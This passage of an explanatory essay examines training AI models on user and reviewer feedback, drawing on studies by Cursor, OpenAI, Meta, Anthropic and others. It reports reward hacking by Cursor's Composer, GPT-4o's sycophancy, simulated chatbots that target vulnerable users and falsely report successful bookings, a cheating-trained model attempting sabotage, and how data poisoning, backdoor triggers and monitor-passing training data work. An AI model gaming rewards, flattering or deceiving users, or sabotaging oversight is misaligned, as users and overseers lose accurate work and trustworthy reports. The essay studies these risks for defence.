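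A reviewer's comment on a line of code would suit this technique well, because the reviewer has already attached it to the place where the agent went wrong. A comment such as "This function is retired, use the new one" could serve as the hint almost unchanged.

### When should the lesson apply?

A model can learn a correction accurately and still apply it in the wrong places. If one user asks for shorter emails, the developer probably doesn't want shorter legal contracts for everyone. *RLVF* (2024) addresses this by having a strong model invent requests where the correction applies, similar requests where it doesn't, and unrelated ones. Preference training then teaches the model being corrected the new behaviour on the first group, while training it to imitate its original answers keeps its behaviour steady on the other two.

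That approach starts from a single clear comment, but users often put several into one message. Li and colleagues have the model split each message into separate points and sort them by comparing each with the original request:

- A "Fix" is something that every fully valid answer needed, such as a correct fact.
- A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as explaining the subject with a kitchen analogy.
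- A "Null" offers no reliable lesson about the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

In the real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. By this count, only about a fifth of what users wrote should change the model's default behaviour.

Li and colleagues leave the main model frozen and train two small sets of added weights. One set, the Generalist, learns the Fixes by self-distillation. Its objective has a second term that keeps it close to the original model:

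KL(trained model ‖ original model given the Fixes) + 0.5 × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The other set, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It receives the request and the Generalist's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or writes an instruction for improving it. The Generalist then follows that instruction once. In one example, the revision shortened the opening of an email to a busy manager and turned two of the questions into bullet points.

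The researchers tested the design by removing parts of it. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Self-distillation from whole replies | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| Fixes and Specs both as default behaviour | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| Fixes as default behaviour, Specs where they apply | 86.4 | 47.7 |
| The same, without examples of leaving an answer alone | 72.2 | 46.4 |

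Making the optional refinements a default cancelled nearly all the benefit of the Fixes. In the last row, a Specialist trained only on examples of making changes made too many of them, and the model followed instructions much less reliably than before any training. A developer who trains a model only on corrections, with no examples of work that needed none, may run into the same problem.

The evidence about defaults is less clear for Ministral3-14B, which scored slightly higher with both kinds of lesson as defaults than with Fixes alone. The full design was still best for both models. The sorting is also imperfect. Another AI model that checked the labels on real conversations agreed with about five in six.

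Under these rules, the comment about the payment function is a Fix only if the original task shows that the function is retired. Otherwise a valid answer could have used the function, and the reviewer's later objection doesn't count as evidence that the task required something else. The comment would then be a Spec at most. But Li and colleagues' instructions for preparing the Specialist's examples exclude details that only the comment shows to be relevant, so the system would probably learn nothing from Monday's review.

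That is the right outcome for weights that many companies share, but the reviewer's company would still have to keep the lesson in written memory or in its own weights.

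## What happened when models were trained on everyday feedback?

Cursor uses the reactions of programmers at many companies to retrain models that all of them share. It started with Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues reported in 2025 that after training on accepted and rejected suggestions, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject 49 instead of 70.

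Programmers accept or reject suggestions to get their own work done, so this feedback is sincere. Sincere feedback has still caused problems, separate from the danger of hostile feedback.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so it can go wrong in more ways than Tab. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor retrains it. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs the new version through a set of tests. If it finds no significant decline, it releases the new version to users. Because a round takes only about five hours, Cursor can release several versions in a day. (The product became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic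 reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

Cursor also trains Composer on simulated tasks, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and that it then behaves differently than it would with real users. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

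Cursor measured the results for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the number of users. For example, if 60 of every 100 edits stayed before and the 2.28% gain is relative, about 61 would stay now. The first two measures depend on what programmers notice, so an edit that calls the retired payment function may count as a success if nobody spots the call.

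Live training has practical limits too. In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a real session provides only one. A bad version also does more harm in live training, because it disrupts somebody's work instead of just wasting some computing time. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the method is still inefficient and can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model long enough to give feedback on it.

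### How Composer gamed its reward

Live training twice taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing better work, a form of reward hacking. The first case involved the tools that Composer calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so those calls earned no negative reward, as other failures did. Training therefore discouraged real attempts at hard tasks but not invalid calls, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

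Composer also started asking needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user to clarify the request instead. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made writing the code a better choice than asking. While monitoring the model, Cursor noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

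Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish. They therefore see each attempted hack as essentially "a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

This argument is partly convincing. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a pointless question will notice. But Cursor found the extra questions because it was tracking how often Composer made edits, and it might have taken much longer to find a habit it wasn't measuring. The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. If users enjoy the result of a hack or can't see it, their reactions will reinforce it.

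Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A version trained for the company with the retired payment function could learn that lesson without affecting anyone else.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users at first seemed to like the new version, but it flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

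OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Unlike Cursor, OpenAI used batch training, and it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It trained each update with several rewards, such as for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer training data and changes to how the model used memory.

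Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the flattery, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. But OpenAI doesn't describe training the same update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

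OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

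OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, for some time. But nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone. The other checks had produced good results, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the users who tried it had reacted well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

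The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Since OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, better ratings in the test couldn't show whether its answers had improved or become more flattering.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, OpenAI could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This partly supports Cursor's view, since real use exposed in days what the tests had missed. However, users' reactions had also been the main argument for releasing the update, and by the time they exposed the problem, the update had reached everyone.

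Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who gets warm praise for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up immediately and regret the plan a year later, but the feedback system has no way to link that regret to the answer. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

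### Hearts for saying goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta had a better way to isolate the effect of users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight approval had in the reward.

The researchers measured approval by the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to replies. Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a smaller model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

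The researchers trained all three versions to be helpful and safe, and two of them to earn hearts as well. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
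| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Users gave no heart to the vast majority of replies in either case, so the gain shows little about what they thought of those replies. The smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%.

Users often add a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore made the model say goodbye more often, even when the user hadn't finished. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Cursor's reward had produced too many questions and Meta's produced too few, because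 neither reward depended on whether a question was needed.

The replies also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also tended to give appropriate refusals low scores, since people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues concluded that the predictor was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

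The researchers say in their introduction that training achieved gains of up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That overstates the result for the version with the 28% gain, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. The score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it is hard to say how much worse the replies were for users. The researchers preferred the smaller weight, which lowered the helpfulness score by about 4% and didn't lead to repeated farewells. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but left that for later work.

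### Harm to a few users

A model's average ratings can improve even if it treats a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulations five months before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on approval and disapproval from users played by other language models.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the desire. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful desires and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

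In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

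Filtering reduced the harm in some settings. Adding ordinary safety training was less effective. In the therapy setting, the chatbot remained harmful even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, although the extra training improved its scores on safety tests. The harmful models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, and did not change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

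All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers. In the therapy setting, the descriptions of these susceptible users usually hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers left out those hints. The experiments show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that ratings can contribute to flattery in a real product, though OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

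Later research has partly filled the gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested how models influence real people in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, finance and health. It measured manipulation by existing models, not the effect of training one on users' approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attempts to train models not to manipulate people have had mixed success. For instance, training a model to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect, much as filtering did with the failed bookings.

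### Small agents trained every night

These cases don't show what happens when a model learns from its own daily work for months with nobody checking the results. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this in 127 runs, which it calls "lives". Most lasted between 14 days and a year.

The agents were small versions of the model Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. Kongsilp froze those weights and trained a small set of added ones. Each day an agent attempted 30 tasks, and a judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, software trained the added weights on the chosen attempts and on lessons from recent days. The agent started the next day with whatever weights that training produced.

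Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Kongsilp scored the agents from 0 to 100 on 50 requests that they never trained on. They began at about 13. The first experiment compared judges, with four or five runs for each:

| Who chose the lessons | Based on | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own scoring | The true result | 63 |
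| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The agent | Its own actions and purchase | 27 |
| The agent | Its actions, its purchase and the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody | No training | 14 |

Agents that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. After a week, they averaged 55 if they judged alone and 45 if they also had the user's reaction, compared with 62 for agents trained on true results. By day 14, all nine self-judging agents scored lower than they had on day 7.

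Kongsilp ran five more self-judging agents, with access to users' reactions, for a year, but the extra time didn't help. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. One agent trained on true results over the same year stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the added weights, including some that froze earlier lessons to protect them, but agents with each design had declined by day 14.

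### When politeness looks like success

Kongsilp then built a separate judge that read users' reactions to decide what the agent should learn. The judge was a small frozen model, so training the agent couldn't change the judge's standards. With users who said plainly whether a purchase was right, agents with this judge averaged 40 after two weeks, while agents that judged themselves averaged 16. There were only five runs of each, so the gap could be due to chance.

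Some of the more realistic users were polite even when the agent failed. One shopper asked for men's loafers and, when the agent bought nothing, thanked it warmly for trying and left. A second version of the judge, trained on a wider range of conversations, gave this reaction the top score. Three of five agents learned from thanks like these on their first night. The next day they scored between 0 and 3, and they never recovered.

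In the third version, Kongsilp had the judge score a reaction only after deciding that it was a clear verdict on the result. With this change, the judge mistook 1.0% of recorded polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five agents scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 for agents trained on true results. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up.

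The stricter judge also rejected many real successes. The four healthy agents got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for those trained on true results. At least 90% of their lessons were correct, yet by day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why. One possible cause is too few lessons. Limiting an agent trained on true results to two lessons a day could test this.

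### Thanked for failing

Shoppers in these simulations knew what the agent had bought. In the last experiment, the agents practised customer service for an airline and a shop, using a benchmark called τ²-bench. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often didn't know whether the agent had done what they asked. One customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer thanked it and ended the conversation.

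The judge interpreted this thanks correctly, as it usually did, but the customers were mistaken. In 80% of the conversations the judge chose as lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. After 30 days, the larger agents' success rate across all test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%.

Even training only on true successes lowered the larger agents' overall success rate, from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often. The agents' success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 11% to 6% in retail and from 32% to 10% in telephone support, which was not in their training. With three runs and small tests, the airline and retail changes could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a model trained only on its successes may get better at what it already does well and lose other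 skills.

Kongsilp compared 97 of the 14-day runs in the shop to see what separated good runs from bad ones. Agents with more failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Excluding the agents trained on true results, it was −0.61.

The relationship is partly circular, because a collapsed agent produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the agents started at about the same level. Among 20 agents whose judge read users' reactions, seven learned from at least one failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the other 12 ended at 28 or higher.

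### What carries over to large models?

Kongsilp's agents are hundreds of times smaller than the largest commercial models, which may judge their own work much better. The rapid decline under self-judging may therefore be specific to small models. Besides having a different judge, the agents that were not trained on true results could retry failed purchases and learn from comparing the two attempts. This extra training may have contributed to their decline.

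The skill the agents learned, completing a purchase, was also very simple. Before training, they did it in only 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on true results, they did it in 99%, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. An agent that "collapsed" had mostly stopped buying anything, and losing that habit is different from losing the ability to write sound code.

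The amount of feedback also matters. An agent whose judge read users' reactions got at most six lessons on its first night, so one bad lesson could make up much of its training. One user's undeserved thanks would hardly affect Composer, which learns from billions of tokens in each round. Cursor also tests each version of Composer, whereas Kongsilp deployed each night's version of the agent even if that version had stopped buying anything.

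But more data only cancels out mistakes that differ from user to user. If most customers thank an agent for cancellations that never happened, training on a million conversations will reinforce the error more than training on a hundred. Interpreting reactions more accurately won't solve this either, because the customers mean what they say. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. A reviewer who reads the code and knows that the payment function is retired can do that, but a manager who sees only that the checkout page works can't.

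## What can go wrong when anyone's feedback can change the model?

A reviewer can lie about the code, and if a developer trains a shared model on that reviewer's feedback, the lie may affect every company that uses the model. Honest feedback carries risks too. Training on one flaw can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks, and a correction may contain secrets that the model later repeats to strangers. These risks would remain even if no model could game the reward.

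### How a few votes can reach everyone

Poisoning means supplying feedback or data to make a model learn something harmful or false. Poisoned feedback changes the weights, which all of a model's users share, while a line planted in an instruction file affects only the agents that load the file.

Suppose someone wants a coding model to use an insecure way of connecting to a payment service more often. They can't edit the model's weights or write training examples, but the model probably produces the insecure version now and then, and they can upvote it each time. If the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to write that version for everyone.

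This might not work, because honest votes should outnumber hostile ones, users can only rate what the model writes, and researchers have often described preference training as changing a model's tone more than its knowledge. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection these factors give. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. For 200 of these, a simulated attacker steered the model into sometimes writing a false or unsafe answer, and upvoted that answer when it appeared. The other 1,800 came with ordinary ratings from a public dataset. The researchers then asked the trained model about the same subjects without the steering.

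| What the attacker promoted | How often the model chose it over the correct answer | How often the model wrote it in reply to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal, the "wag" | 5% before, 65% after | The model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | The model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The model's score on a general test hardly moved, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

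The last row matters most for review, because programmers ask a coding model open questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn what it knows. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, the model gave the false answer to only 16% of open questions. An attacker would therefore probably find it easier to make a model recommend a retired function it already knows than one that doesn't exist.

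Honest votes gave little protection in the tests on financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They suspect that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary examples concern other things and don't counteract this.

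Other research on this point is mixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The amount of clean data made no difference. But it also cites a study of human preference data in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request.

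The training method also matters. The results in the table come from a method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. With direct preference optimisation, which compares pairs of answers, the figures were only about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable, which overstates their similarity. They also tested only two small models, with far less feedback than Cursor uses in one round of training. The experiments show that ordinary users' votes can train unwanted behaviour into a model, but not how many votes this would take in a commercial product.

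### Trolls and honest dissenters

Developers have known since at least 2016 that hostile users turn up quickly. On 23 March that year, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter. Within hours it was repeating users' racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The company's head of research apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay is better evidence about users than about training, because a chatbot can repeat a remark from its context without any change to its weights.

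Meta expected trolls when it released BlenderBot 3 in 2022, a chatbot intended to improve through conversations with the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from the helpful users and ignore the trolls.

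The main experiment trained a small model to tell safe remarks from unsafe ones. The training data was 200 labelled remarks from about 20 simulated users. In most versions of the experiment, half of the users were trolls. One kind of troll reversed the correct label 80% of the time. Another kind submitted only subtly offensive remarks and labelled them all safe. The table shows how often the trained model was wrong.

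| Filtering before training | Honest users only | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who call offensive remarks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Drop exactly the trolls' false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The filters compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on other people's labels. Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to offend repeatedly. When Ju and colleagues looked for trolls in real BlenderBot conversations, judging users by their whole record also worked better than judging each message separately.

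However, both filters did worse than no filter against the trolls who called offensive remarks safe. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled offensive remarks, so there was nothing reliable to compare the false labels with. They consider this kind of troll realistic.

The filters treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty, which is another weakness when the feedback comes from expert reviewers. If one company has retired a payment function that everyone else still uses, its reviewers will keep rejecting code that other reviewers accept, and a filter might discard their corrections as trolling.

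### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training can also do unintended harm. In the best-known example, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment* quotes one answer: "Humans should be enslaved by AI." The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and their study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

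Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They trained models on bad advice, used reinforcement learning, and even used data that looked harmless or was unrelated to the resulting behaviour.

One explanation is that the model learns to play a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) searched the model's internal activity for patterns that changed during training, and found some that correspond to a "misaligned persona". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that these patterns both predict and control the bad behaviour. A model trained on insecure code may in effect take on the character of someone who would write such code, and then answer other questions in that character.

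Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to write bad code without becoming misaligned more generally if the developer adds a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to keep its other behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, training favours general misalignment, which fits the training data better and is less affected by small disturbances to the model.

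Most corrections should push in the opposite direction, since a reviewer replaces bad code with good. Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, thinks the effects of narrow training on good behaviour may also spread, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview. The danger comes from flaws that reviewers reward by mistake. If they keep approving insecure code because it works, the developer will unintentionally train the model on much the same material as in the original experiment.

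Reward hacking can spread in the same way. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on programming tasks. When Anthropic had the model help with safety research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage. By this account, a habit like Composer's invalid tool calls could do more harm than wasting time, though Cursor reported no wider effect.

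Some findings suggest that ordinary corrections are less risky than the deliberately wrong, model-written data behind most of the striking results. When Wang and colleagues used flawed answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned before training. Training a misaligned model on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment.

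The flaw may not be completely gone, however. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which the standard remedies, including further training on good examples, stopped the bad answers to ordinary questions, but the bad answers returned when a question resembled the original training data. A coding model could therefore pass a general test and still misbehave in the kind of project where it picked up the flaw.

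Methods for measuring misalignment are also weak. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that these methods have changed little since the first study, and that models with the same overall score can be misaligned in different ways. Some bad answers may also reflect lost ability rather than bad intent. A developer can't yet take one low misalignment score as proof that a batch of corrections did no harm.

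### Harmful data can pass inspection

A developer could have software inspect every correction before training and remove anything suspicious. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues tested this kind of defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026). They asked Claude for training examples that would teach a small research model to misbehave and still pass a monitor similar to one that Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

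The researchers deliberately set up the experiment to favour Claude. It could practise against the monitor, which most users can't do, and the monitor is only one of several defences. They never deployed the resulting models. Still, the experiment produced data that passed the monitor and taught harmful behaviour. Many people ask chatbots to help with stories, so a developer can't solve the problem by treating all fiction as suspicious.

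Filtering can fail even without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Another model had written the answers in the training data. Leaving some small sets of requests out of training didn't remove the habits, but having a different model answer those requests did. The habits seem to have come from the model that wrote the original answers, and a filter for blackmail or wrong dates may miss that model's influence.

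Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poisoning more effective. In one experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users and trained again. This time the model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and everyone else's in English.

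This relies partly on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from the output of another model that shares its starting weights, even if the output seems unrelated to the trait. But Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in other settings. The figures below are for inputs that contain the trigger, such as the name Michael.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
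|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Bird names that have gone out of use | Talks like someone from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Cheating on small tasks, with a prompt that asks for it | Gives misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
| Images of digits with a white patch and a false label | Misreads other digits with the patch | 10% | 61% |

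The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. The task (writing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together in them, so the model could link German to either one. Training tends to favour the task, and nobody sees the result because ordinary conversations don't involve lists of numbers. Clean lists without Michael rule out the task, so the model links German to the name instead.

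They express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n𝒸))

Here nₚ and n𝒸 are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use illustrative values of 50 and 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. Because the constants are only illustrative, the closeness of this result to 72% isn't evidence for the formula. The formula also can't explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works alone.

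When the researchers removed the names from the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine versions of the German experiment they tried. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions also reduced it to zero, and Qwen needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything. The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers built for the purpose.

Pooled corrections could meet these conditions by accident. One company's corrections will often mention its name, products or in-house software, and any of these could act as a trigger. Other companies' corrections to similar code would supply the clean contrast. A developer who tested one company's data alone might find nothing wrong, then create a hidden fault by adding the other companies' data. The same contrast might also help by teaching a shared model to avoid the old payment function only when it works on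 that company's code.

### What a correction gives away

A shared model that had learned this lesson would also have learned something about the company's payment system. The most useful corrections often contain information the model had no access to, and much of it is confidential. When clinicians add laboratory results to an AI scribe's notes, for example, a developer who collects the revisions receives facts about patients that the scribe never had. Even a thumbs-down can send the developer the whole conversation.

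A model can memorise some of its training text and later reproduce it, and Hillel and colleagues cite earlier work on retrieving training data from models. Repeated text is more likely to be memorised. This is a problem for corrections to a frozen model, because a reviewer who has to write the same comment 50 times a year supplies 50 copies of it.

Removing names before training protects patients better than it protects companies. A reviewer's comment that an old function stores card numbers unencrypted is dangerous even if it doesn't name the company. An attacker who saw the comment in the model's output might not know whose system it describes, but could try several likely ones.

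People outside the developer can rarely tell whether a model has learned from their work. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, describes one example. OpenAI researchers told Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, that an internal model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Buckmaster and a collaborator had worked on the problem for a year and put their drafts into Codex, so Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions. The question isn't evidence that it had, and a capable model could have found the proof independently. But Buckmaster couldn't check the answer by looking at the model's weights.

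If a secret gets into the weights, the developer can remove it by going back to an earlier copy of the model and repeating all the later training without that correction. Doing this even once is expensive, and if the model learns from thousands of hospitals and companies, the developer could get requests to remove secrets every week. The developer can also train the model not to repeat the secret, but that may only hide it.

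### Keeping the lessons inside one organisation

The risk of disclosing an organisation's secrets falls most when its corrections change only its own copy of the model's weights, because competitors can't question a model they have no access to. If the lessons are stored in a separate layer of added weights, the organisation can also delete that layer to remove a secret, but it then loses every lesson.

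Some secrets have to stay within part of an organisation. A hospital receptionist shouldn't be able to learn about a patient's psychiatric history from a model trained on the psychiatrists' corrections. A law firm may have to prevent two teams from seeing each other's cases. If corrections are stored as written notes, the software can check who is asking before it supplies one, but if the model is trained on them, everyone who uses the same weights has access to whatever it learned.

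Poisoning by strangers also becomes harder, and a successful attack harms only one organisation. The organisation knows its reviewers and can ask them about odd feedback, while OpenAI can hardly question millions of anonymous voters. But one resentful employee, or someone with a stolen password, supplies a much larger share of the feedback. If Hillel and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a few hundred could be enough whether the group giving feedback is large or small. In a small team, a filter also has fewer honest users to compare with a suspicious one.

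Making a model private barely reduces the risk of unintended generalisation. Rewarding insecure code could change a private model's character as easily as a shared one's. Fewer people would be harmed, but fewer would be able to notice, and a company that writes payment software is unlikely to test whether its coding model has become malicious. The effect that Clarke and colleagues found might be somewhat weaker, because a company name that appears in every correction can't distinguish some corrections from others, though a project or team name still could.

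## Does review still work as a check once the model is trained on it?

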